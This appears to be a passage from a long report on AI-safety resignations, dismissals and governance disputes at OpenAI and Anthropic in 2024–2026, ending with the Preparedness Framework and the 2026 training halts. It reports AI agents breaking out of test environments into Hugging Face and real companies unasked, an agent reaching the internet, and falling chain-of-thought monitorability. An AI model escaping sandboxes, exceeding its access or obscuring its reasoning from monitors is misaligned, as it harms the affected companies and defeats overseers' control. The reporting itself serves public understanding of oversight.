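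He added two qualifications that most retellings leave out. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. The statement also described readiness in October 2024, and he left open whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time. He said that depended on how safety and security culture developed, on regulation, and on how hard safety turned out to be, among other things. He thought the gaps were big enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

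Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. First, OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications, that he could not publish on all the subjects he cared about. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but said "for me the constraints have become too much". Second, he wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. Third, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

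Others had described the same pressure on publishing. Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly found fault with OpenAI.

Brundage argued for working outside OpenAI mainly because no single company controls the incentives that affect safety. Safety costs a company money, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Companies also can't verify how careful their rivals are, so each assumes the others will skimp on safety and is tempted to do the same. An adviser inside OpenAI can try to make it more careful but can do little about the suspicion between companies. Regulation could help, as could better ways for a company to prove that it is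 being safe without revealing its secrets. He expected dozens of companies to have systems that could pose catastrophic risks within a few years, so good behaviour by one company would be even further from enough.

Brundage applied similar reasoning to countries. He thought that treating AI as a contest with one winner would encourage both China and democracies to cut corners, though many people in the industry wanted democracies to race against China. He also thought China would very likely stay behind but could still build very sophisticated systems.

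He also expected people to take him more seriously after he left. When someone at an AI company says that progress is very fast and governments must hurry, listeners often dismiss it as hype. He would lose access to some inside information, but he thought public information was enough to justify the urgency. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote independent audits of AI companies.

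Brundage wrote that for most people OpenAI was one of the most impactful places they could work, especially on safety and security, and that he was excited to see it invest more in safety culture. In a parting message that Obsolete reproduced, he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the cost of raising concerns and that they had an obligation to speak up. Like Leike, he urged the staff to improve the company's culture, but he did not repeat Leike's claim that products had displaced safety.

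Obsolete suspected that Brundage was holding back criticism, and suggested that he might have done so to keep safety-minded people joining OpenAI. The newsletter quoted a commenter who doubted that an adviser could have run out of advice and concluded that the executives had stopped listening. It also noted that his departure coincided with reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company as a condition of keeping $6.6 billion in new investment. Brundage had worried about OpenAI's first for-profit arm in 2019 before accepting it.

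This is possible, and Brundage did criticise the company more sharply after he left. In March 2025, for example, he accused it of rewriting the history of its cautious release of GPT-2. OpenAI had also offered his new venture money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no right to review its publications. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence. But his stated reasons are enough to explain the move, and his main finding was blunt. OpenAI had employed him to assess its readiness, and he said publicly that it was not ready.

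OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff joined other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to hand over some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. He did not say who would advise the board on readiness after him.

### Four more exits in the winter of 2024

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2021, resigned three weeks after Brundage. In a message to colleagues, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he said he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, a period that began with the attempt to remove Altman. He said these questions made it harder to trust that his work would "benefit the world long-term". Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying that there was "no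 single main driver" for his resignation. He said the "making AGI" part of the mission seemed well on track, but he had found it much harder to contribute to making AGI go well.

Ngo later wrote in an online discussion that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in his decision to leave, but that bad safety policies had not. Staff can doubt that a company's leaders will follow its rules even when the rules are sensible, and in that case better rules would not have persuaded Ngo to stay.

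Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, also left in November. She said that after seven years she was ready to reset and explore something new. She praised her team's work and did not publicly criticize OpenAI. Obsolete reported that she joined Murati's start-up the following year.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left within weeks of him. Futurism reported that his resignation had prompted hers. She told colleagues that with the AGI Readiness team gone, she saw no place at OpenAI to continue her policy research, which included testing for dangerous capabilities and studying whether AI systems might be sentient. Some of the changes over the previous year had also unsettled her, and so had the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

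Campbell also asked colleagues to consider that "our current approach to safety might not be sufficient" for the far more powerful systems they expected this decade. She raised this as a possibility and offered no results to support it. In 2026, Leike, who is much more optimistic, conceded something similar about superintelligence.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years working on safety there, and announced his departure in January 2025. He called the race to AGI a "risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Adler said that no laboratory had a solution to alignment and that racing made it less likely anyone would find one in time. Much like Brundage, he said that even a company that wants to be careful has to worry about rivals cutting corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to go faster.

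In April 2025 Adler, Krueger and Kokotajlo signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure, Fortune reported. Scott Aaronson, who had vouched a year earlier for his colleagues' sincerity about safety, also signed. His positions are consistent, because a company with sincere staff may still depart from its mission when it needs to raise billions of dollars.

### The Mission Alignment team, 2024 to 2026

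Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity.

The word "alignment" in the team's name is misleading, because the team was concerned with keeping the company to its mission rather than with controlling AI systems. The Next Web's description of it as Superalignment's successor therefore fits only loosely. It was closer to a successor to Brundage's team, from which it took some projects. Its creation is thus weaker evidence than it might seem of how alignment research was going after the merger.

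OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Panda (2026) reported in Business Today that Achiam became "chief futurist", a role he said would also serve the mission. On 8 July 2026 he announced that he would leave OpenAI on 24 July, after nine years there and less than six months in the new job. According to the Chinese news site ScienceNet, he said he had no particular reason for leaving and that people could now work for the mission outside the leading laboratories.

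OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams between May 2024 and February 2026. It spread each team's staff across other teams, so the work may have continued, but outsiders could no longer see who was responsible for it. The company also lost the groups best placed to say that it was falling behind on its long-term goals.

### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. It attracted attention mainly for the statement that "the world is in peril", by which Sharma meant a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example of Anthropic giving in to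 that pressure. He planned to study poetry.

The letter is weak evidence that Anthropic was no better than OpenAI, because it criticises Anthropic only in general terms and does not say that the company's safeguards were failing. Many readers took it as evidence of this because Anthropic had attracted several of OpenAI's critics.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI the same week and explained why in The New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a business built on advertising would come to use this information to manipulate them. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. She expected the first advertisements to follow those rules, but thought the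 revenue would give OpenAI a strong incentive to weaken the rules later.

Her subject was far from superintelligence, but her argument resembles Saunders' and Brundage's because she doubted that a company would keep its promises when its incentives pushed against them. She is also one of the few departing employees to make a prediction that outsiders can check, by watching whether OpenAI keeps its rules on advertising.

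### What the ten leavers judged

The table sorts the ten resignations by the main thing each person judged. It leaves out the two dismissals, as well as Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo.

| What the person judged | Person | Left | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical approach | Nobody | — | — |
| The company's priorities or leaders | Saunders | February 2024 | AI companies can't be trusted to decide about AGI alone |
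| The company's priorities or leaders | Krueger | May 2024 | OpenAI needs better decisions, accountability and transparency |
| The company's priorities or leaders | Schulman | August 2024 | Favourable: OpenAI's leaders support alignment research |
| The company's priorities or leaders | Ngo | November 2024 | OpenAI's leaders are not trustworthy |
| The company's priorities or leaders | Campbell | Late 2024 | OpenAI no longer has a place for her kind of work |
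| The whole industry's readiness | Brundage | October 2024 | No leading laboratory is ready for AGI, and nor is the world |
| The whole industry's readiness | Adler | November 2024 | The race to AGI is a very risky gamble |
| Another matter | Sharma | February 2026 | The world faces many connected crises |
| Another matter | Hitzig | February 2026 | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to manipulate users |
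| Nothing stated | Weng | November 2024 | — |

Five of the ten mainly judged the company, and one of those five praised it. Two judged the whole industry, two were concerned with something else, and one gave no verdict. Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, Saunders also criticized other companies, and Sharma's letter touches on Anthropic's conduct.

Moving them would not fill the empty row. Saunders and Adler said that nobody had solved alignment, and Campbell said that current methods might not be enough, but OpenAI had said the same in July 2023 when it announced the Superalignment team. None of the ten reported an experiment or an internal result showing that the team's approach had failed. This is partly because of their jobs. Krueger, Brundage, Ngo and Campbell worked on policy or governance, and Hitzig is an economist. Only Saunders and Schulman had recently worked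 on aligning future models, and they disagreed about whether OpenAI was giving that work enough support.

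## Resignations, dismissals and warnings from current staff, July to October 2026

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was the next senior safety figure to leave. Wired first reported his departure on 10 July 2026, two days after Achiam announced his own. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His job covered aligning OpenAI's models and testing them for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

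### OpenAI rearranges its safety teams

As Heidecke left, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

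Having one person lead both safety and research fits OpenAI's 2024 case for integrating the two, because she can change a training run herself instead of asking another department to do it. But if a safety team wants to delay a model and a research team wants to finish it, she now has to settle the disagreement, and it may never reach the board.

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its list of departures includes Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage. Turnover is high, but the people listed left for different reasons. Leike left in protest, while Brundage mostly wanted more freedom to publish.

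A second change led to a public dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas of work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seemed to have lost their job. The Next Web wrote on 17 August that OpenAI had described the reorganisation as streamlining before its planned stock market listing.

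The next day a spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether several specialists who share a boss still count as a team.

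OpenAI would presumably say that Jain, who already had Heidecke's old job to do, was responsible for looking at all the risks together. The Next Web argued that no single team saw all of them any more. Outsiders could at least check this work more easily than Superalignment's after 2024, because the Preparedness Framework was public and OpenAI issued a safety report with each major model.

### The July letter

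In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI.

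NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the letter as a call for the slowdown itself. Nolan describes a weaker request, since a company could help develop such tools and never use them. People who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down may have found the weaker request easier to sign.

Roughly 30% of the new letter's signatories, 394 people, worked at OpenAI. The Right to Warn letter of 2024, which was about the right to speak, had 13 signatories, and the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The new letter, which was about how fast the companies should go, had roughly a hundred times as many signatories.

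The letter also challenges one of Leike's defences of the Superalignment plan, that people would automate AI research whatever his team did. The signatories treated this automation as something companies and governments might be able to control. But a slowdown would help alignment researchers only if it affected capabilities work more than alignment work, and the two are hard to separate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, partly in response to the letter, according to Nolan. But on 8 September OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, about a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

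### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on the day of that briefing, Tuesday 8 September, and announced it in seven posts on X. (Nolan dates the posts to Monday, but the Associated Press report in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) give Tuesday.) He was leaving the industry after three years of working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

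Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

He thought OpenAI acted as it did because many people there had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". They believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the danger.

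An example with invented numbers shows why understanding the risk better might not change what a company does. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds superintelligence first and at 20% if a less careful rival does. On those numbers it should keep going. If its researchers then learn that the danger is twice as great in both cases, the figures become 20% and 40%, and it should still keep going. The answer changes only if there is a third option, such as an agreement under which everyone stops and the risk falls to 5%. No company can bring that about alone. At most one company can be the most careful, but every company that believes it is will reason this way.

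Brundage had described the same trap in 2024. Coxon added that the argument requires "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", because a company that relies on it has to rule out the third option, which he did not think anyone had done. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made American companies more likely to agree to slow down. He said a global race would be harder to prevent and that doing so might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

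Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the researcher had not answered the most essential question, what people should do about the threat. The complaint is partly unfair, because he named two measures and asked researchers at the companies to demand different conditions. But he did not say who would impose a ban or how anyone would check that China was observing it, and a proposal to stop a global race depends on those details.

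Coxon's evidence about Anthropic is thinner than "three years" suggests. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a critical but fairly sympathetic blog post, cites a report that Coxon joined the company only in July 2026, so he had been there for about two months. He also worked on pretraining and reported nothing about how any alignment method had performed. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc pointed out, he did not call it fake. He left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, which suggests he was sincere, though it cost him less than Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose.

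His thread reached far more people than any earlier resignation post. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February. paddo attributes this to the replies, in which people still working at the companies confirmed the thread's claims. That may be part of the reason, but the Wall Street Journal had published an interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and the Hugging Face attack had already made rogue AI front-page news.

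### What Hubinger and Marks said while staying

A note by the journalist Yashar Ali (2026) shows that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied to Coxon the same evening. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that people at the company really believed AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%.

Hubinger believed Anthropic was doing its best, but he wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on the way to solving the problem. He was still in charge of much of the technical work when he wrote this. None of the ten people who had resigned between 2024 and early 2026 had judged the technical work this directly.

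He had been making a similar case inside Anthropic for almost a year. His November 2025 essay, posted on LessWrong as evhub, was a public version of a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier. He thanked Leike, Samuel Marks, Joe Benton and the Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan, among others, for their comments. So senior people at the company had read his reasons for worrying long before Coxon resigned. In September, Hubinger added the probability and the flat statement that there was no plan.

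Hubinger's statement is closer to Leike's optimism in January than it sounds. Leike wants an automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence, and he has never claimed to know what it will find. Someone can support that approach and still say that no plan exists for aligning superintelligence. They seem to differ more about the odds. In 2023 Leike put the chance of eventual success at 85%, and Hubinger's statement sounds less confident than that.

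As Anthropic's head of alignment science, Hubinger is well placed to judge the risk of human extinction. He also had reasons to keep quiet about it, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was reportedly hoping for a valuation of close to $2 trillion. But his 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI at 10%. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, and the survey question was not limited to that period.

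Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which supports Coxon's claim about private fears. Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon had stressed only the second reason at Anthropic, which is more flattering to the company.

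Marks said that developers could not yet align their models reliably and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He cited recent cases in which models from several developers, including Anthropic, had hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed such a case, about a week apart.

The incidents also complicate Leike's good news from January. Marks's word "nudge" fits the extra training data that had almost eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Average behaviour can improve a great deal while rare failures remain and become more serious, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Nolan reports that executives at both companies also say stronger models follow users' intentions better most of the time but can do worse things when they don't.

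Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety employees wrote that they too thought the companies should slow down, paddo reports. These people all worked in the same small field and many had discussed the subject with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than as many independent judgments would be. It does show that Coxon had not invented or exaggerated what his colleagues believed.

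### What Anthropic had said it would do

In March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, Anthropic described in its essay "Core Views on AI Safety" what it would do if alignment turned out to be too hard. The essay set out three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, methods like RLHF are already most of the solution. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but scientists can prevent it with enough effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

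Anthropic said that in the pessimistic scenario its job would be to collect evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous AI. If the outlook were only slightly better, the response might be to concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The company promised to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

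This comes closer to a test of the plan than anything OpenAI published in 2023, because Anthropic named what should follow from failure, including a halt. It also put the burden of proof on the optimists, as Leike had done in his 2022 essay. But Anthropic did not say what evidence would show which scenario it was in, who would decide, or by when. Its staff could therefore agree on every fact in Hubinger's post and still disagree about whether it was time to act.

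Hubinger's statement does not show that Anthropic was in the pessimistic scenario, because a company can have no plan yet for a problem that is hard but solvable, and he did not say alignment was impossible. But if Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and thinks the company is not clearly on track, it is difficult to argue that Anthropic has enough evidence to rule that scenario out. Under its own promise about the burden of proof, it should then have been acting as if alignment might fail.

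In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which did not address Coxon's argument. But on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which paddo compares closely with Coxon's thread. The essay opens with the same two worries: AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

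But Amodei did not accept a halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had said that a private company should not be the one to launch this "endgame", while under Amodei's proposal Anthropic would decide its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Sam Altman backed the plan and promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators more access, so the plan had some effect on Anthropic's main rival within a day. paddo's conclusion that Amodei gave up nothing and changed nothing by agreeing with Coxon was therefore too harsh, or at least too early. Still, neither company had agreed that its fear of the other was a bad reason to continue.

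The argument about Anthropic's strategy was continuing at the end of November. In the long essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) inferred from the company's behaviour that it meant to race to the most capable AI it thought it could control, then pause and use up its lead over competitors doing alignment research. On this reading, it would then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that makes the world safe from dangerous AI.

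This is one outsider's interpretation, and Anthropic has not described its strategy in those words. CA23 gives it some credit, noting that very few other plans are fully laid out, that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's, and that the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. CA23's main objection is that the pause for alignment research can last only as long as Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which CA23 expects to be less than a month. OpenAI had given the Superalignment team four years for the same problem. The strategy also specifies when Anthropic would do the research but not how it would succeed, so it is compatible with Hubinger's statement that there is no plan.

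### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The next confrontation at OpenAI was over its dismissal of three members of the safety staff, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

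Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered a week later in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also posted an account of the dismissal on X. Contact with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, is central to the dispute. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the attack. The table combines the letter with the posts, as reported by NPR and by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

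| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
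| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

All three denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September, which said OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that might make it harder to monitor. They said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

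OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the company said publicly on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company gave no details of any violation.

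Some facts favour OpenAI. Because 394 of its employees had signed the July letter, asking for a slowdown can't have set these three apart. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Korbak and Balesni accept that they communicated extensively with people outside the company. An employer may also have good reasons not to publish personnel files. If OpenAI found that they had shared something serious, describing it could spread the information further.

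OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear is harder to accept. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had never faced an investigation like the one into Hugging Face and was developing the rules as it went. If so, staff could easily have broken a rule without knowing it, or followed one that later changed. Balesni said that board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies and that he understood them to support it. They could confirm or deny this without revealing secrets. Korbak said he received his reason only verbally, so there is no document to compare with OpenAI's later statements.

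The case resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, which also followed contact with outside researchers. In both cases the company could plausibly cite a rule, and the employee could plausibly claim to have followed normal practice. California's whistleblower law would probably help little here, because it does not cover disclosures to a nonprofit evaluator.

Whatever the three did, their former colleagues had to guess what work with outsiders was allowed. Safety researchers routinely work with outside experts, and Korbak and colleagues argued that the freedom to do so is a safety mechanism. They feared that staff would now become cautious about it, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. They asked OpenAI to set out in writing how employees may work with such organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September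 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

Their remaining recommendation was the most technical, and it is more informative about the state of alignment work than the dispute is. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. People or other models can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had started a paper with researchers across the industry that described this as a fragile opportunity, because a change in training or design could make the text less informative or remove it.

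They now wrote that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". Korbak had worked at OpenAI on finding the cause of such a drop in models of Astra's class. Pachocki, still OpenAI's chief scientist, had said publicly that monitorability was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction". None of the earlier leavers had offered a finding about a particular safety method that the company's own research leadership confirmed.

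It also weakens Leike's hope that people will be able to judge an automated alignment researcher by reading its work. A model's finished research might stay readable after its private reasoning became unreadable, but reviewers would have lost one of their best ways to tell a helpful system from one that only pretends to help.

Korbak and colleagues proposed that as long as companies rely on monitoring chains of thought for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that further reduce how much those chains of thought reveal. The proposal has most of what the 2023 tests lacked, because researchers can measure how much a chain of thought reveals and a decline would have a definite consequence. It still needs a threshold and someone to apply it. OpenAI's research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, so outsiders can hold OpenAI to this one if it publishes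 the measurements for each new model.

They closed with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had posted in November 2023 when demanding Altman's return.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned in the same week and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and had led transparency work on its safety team. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to a summary of his essay in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元. On 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to join him. TechCrunch covered the essay and reported no connection with the three dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

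Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He accepted that the company had "thrived by trial and error", but wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. The approach fixes problems after they occur, and at some point a failure could be too large to recover from.

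Robinson's main example was the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards, but in a later incident a monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later, 新智元 reports. Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation on 9 September. Christiano thought there was a serious risk that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Christiano sits on the Safety and Security Committee, one of the three bodies to which Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter.

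Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He said one person pressing the wrong button should not be able to cause a disaster. He also said that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

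Redundancy is powerful when the layers fail independently. If a plant has three independent safeguards and each fails once in a hundred emergencies, all three will fail together once in a million. But if a single cause can defeat all of them, they could fail together as often as once in a hundred. Unlike a reactor, a model might try to get past its safeguards, a possibility OpenAI had included in 2023 when it listed assumptions that could break. Extra layers would still help a great deal with weaker models and against human error, such as a badly configured test environment, but they would help less than the reactor comparison suggests against a model that understands its safeguards.

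Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model, and they learned some of what they know from accidents. In 2023, Yann LeCun had used jet engines to argue the opposite, that developers would make AI safe by refining it step by step. Aviation did improve that way, because each crash was a limited disaster that investigators could study. Robinson's argument is strongest if the worst AI failure would not be limited, which LeCun doubts. They disagree more about how bad the first serious failure could be than about engineering.

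Robinson seems to have recognised that existing engineering was not enough. He wanted companies to borrow from other industries, but also to develop a new science for making sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before they built markedly stronger systems. The Superalignment team had set out to solve a similar problem. He doubted that companies would do this on their own and concluded that outside pressure was needed.

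He called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he thought necessary. His criticism repeats Leike's 2024 complaint about products and safety culture. He had seen 12 of those launches and could be specific about the process. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) placed him in a "growing chorus" of employees raising alarms.

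An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. Robinson wanted layers of protection like these, though most of them came after the failures he described. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

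## What the companies' own rules stopped in 2026

OpenAI had written rules, called the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model was becoming too capable for its safeguards. It published the first version in December 2023, while the Superalignment team still existed, and in the summer of 2026 it was using the version from April 2025. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly halted training, testing or a release, but the Framework accounts for only some of these halts.

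### How the Preparedness Framework works

The rules cover only "severe harm", which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must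 "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Management can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Saunders objected in 2024 that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers, and management still makes the decision.

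The Framework has no threshold for how misaligned a model may be. A model's tendency to deceive people or undermine its safeguards matters mainly once its other capabilities are dangerous. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It also says that the Framework isn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

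Part of the Framework may now have legal force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of the older document to the company's duties under California and European Union rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could therefore violate California's SB 53 by ignoring those parts.

### The halts of August 2026

The table lists the halts of 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts discussed below.

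| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What ended it | Did an earlier rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on Astra that missed new security controls | Signs of Critical cyber capability | From 7 August, varying by project | Moving each project to a more secure environment | Yes, but OpenAI was still writing the controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring | Partly |
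| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Partly |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Blocks in two independent layers | No, only for the run involved |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on two alignment tests | From 28 September | — | No published rule did |
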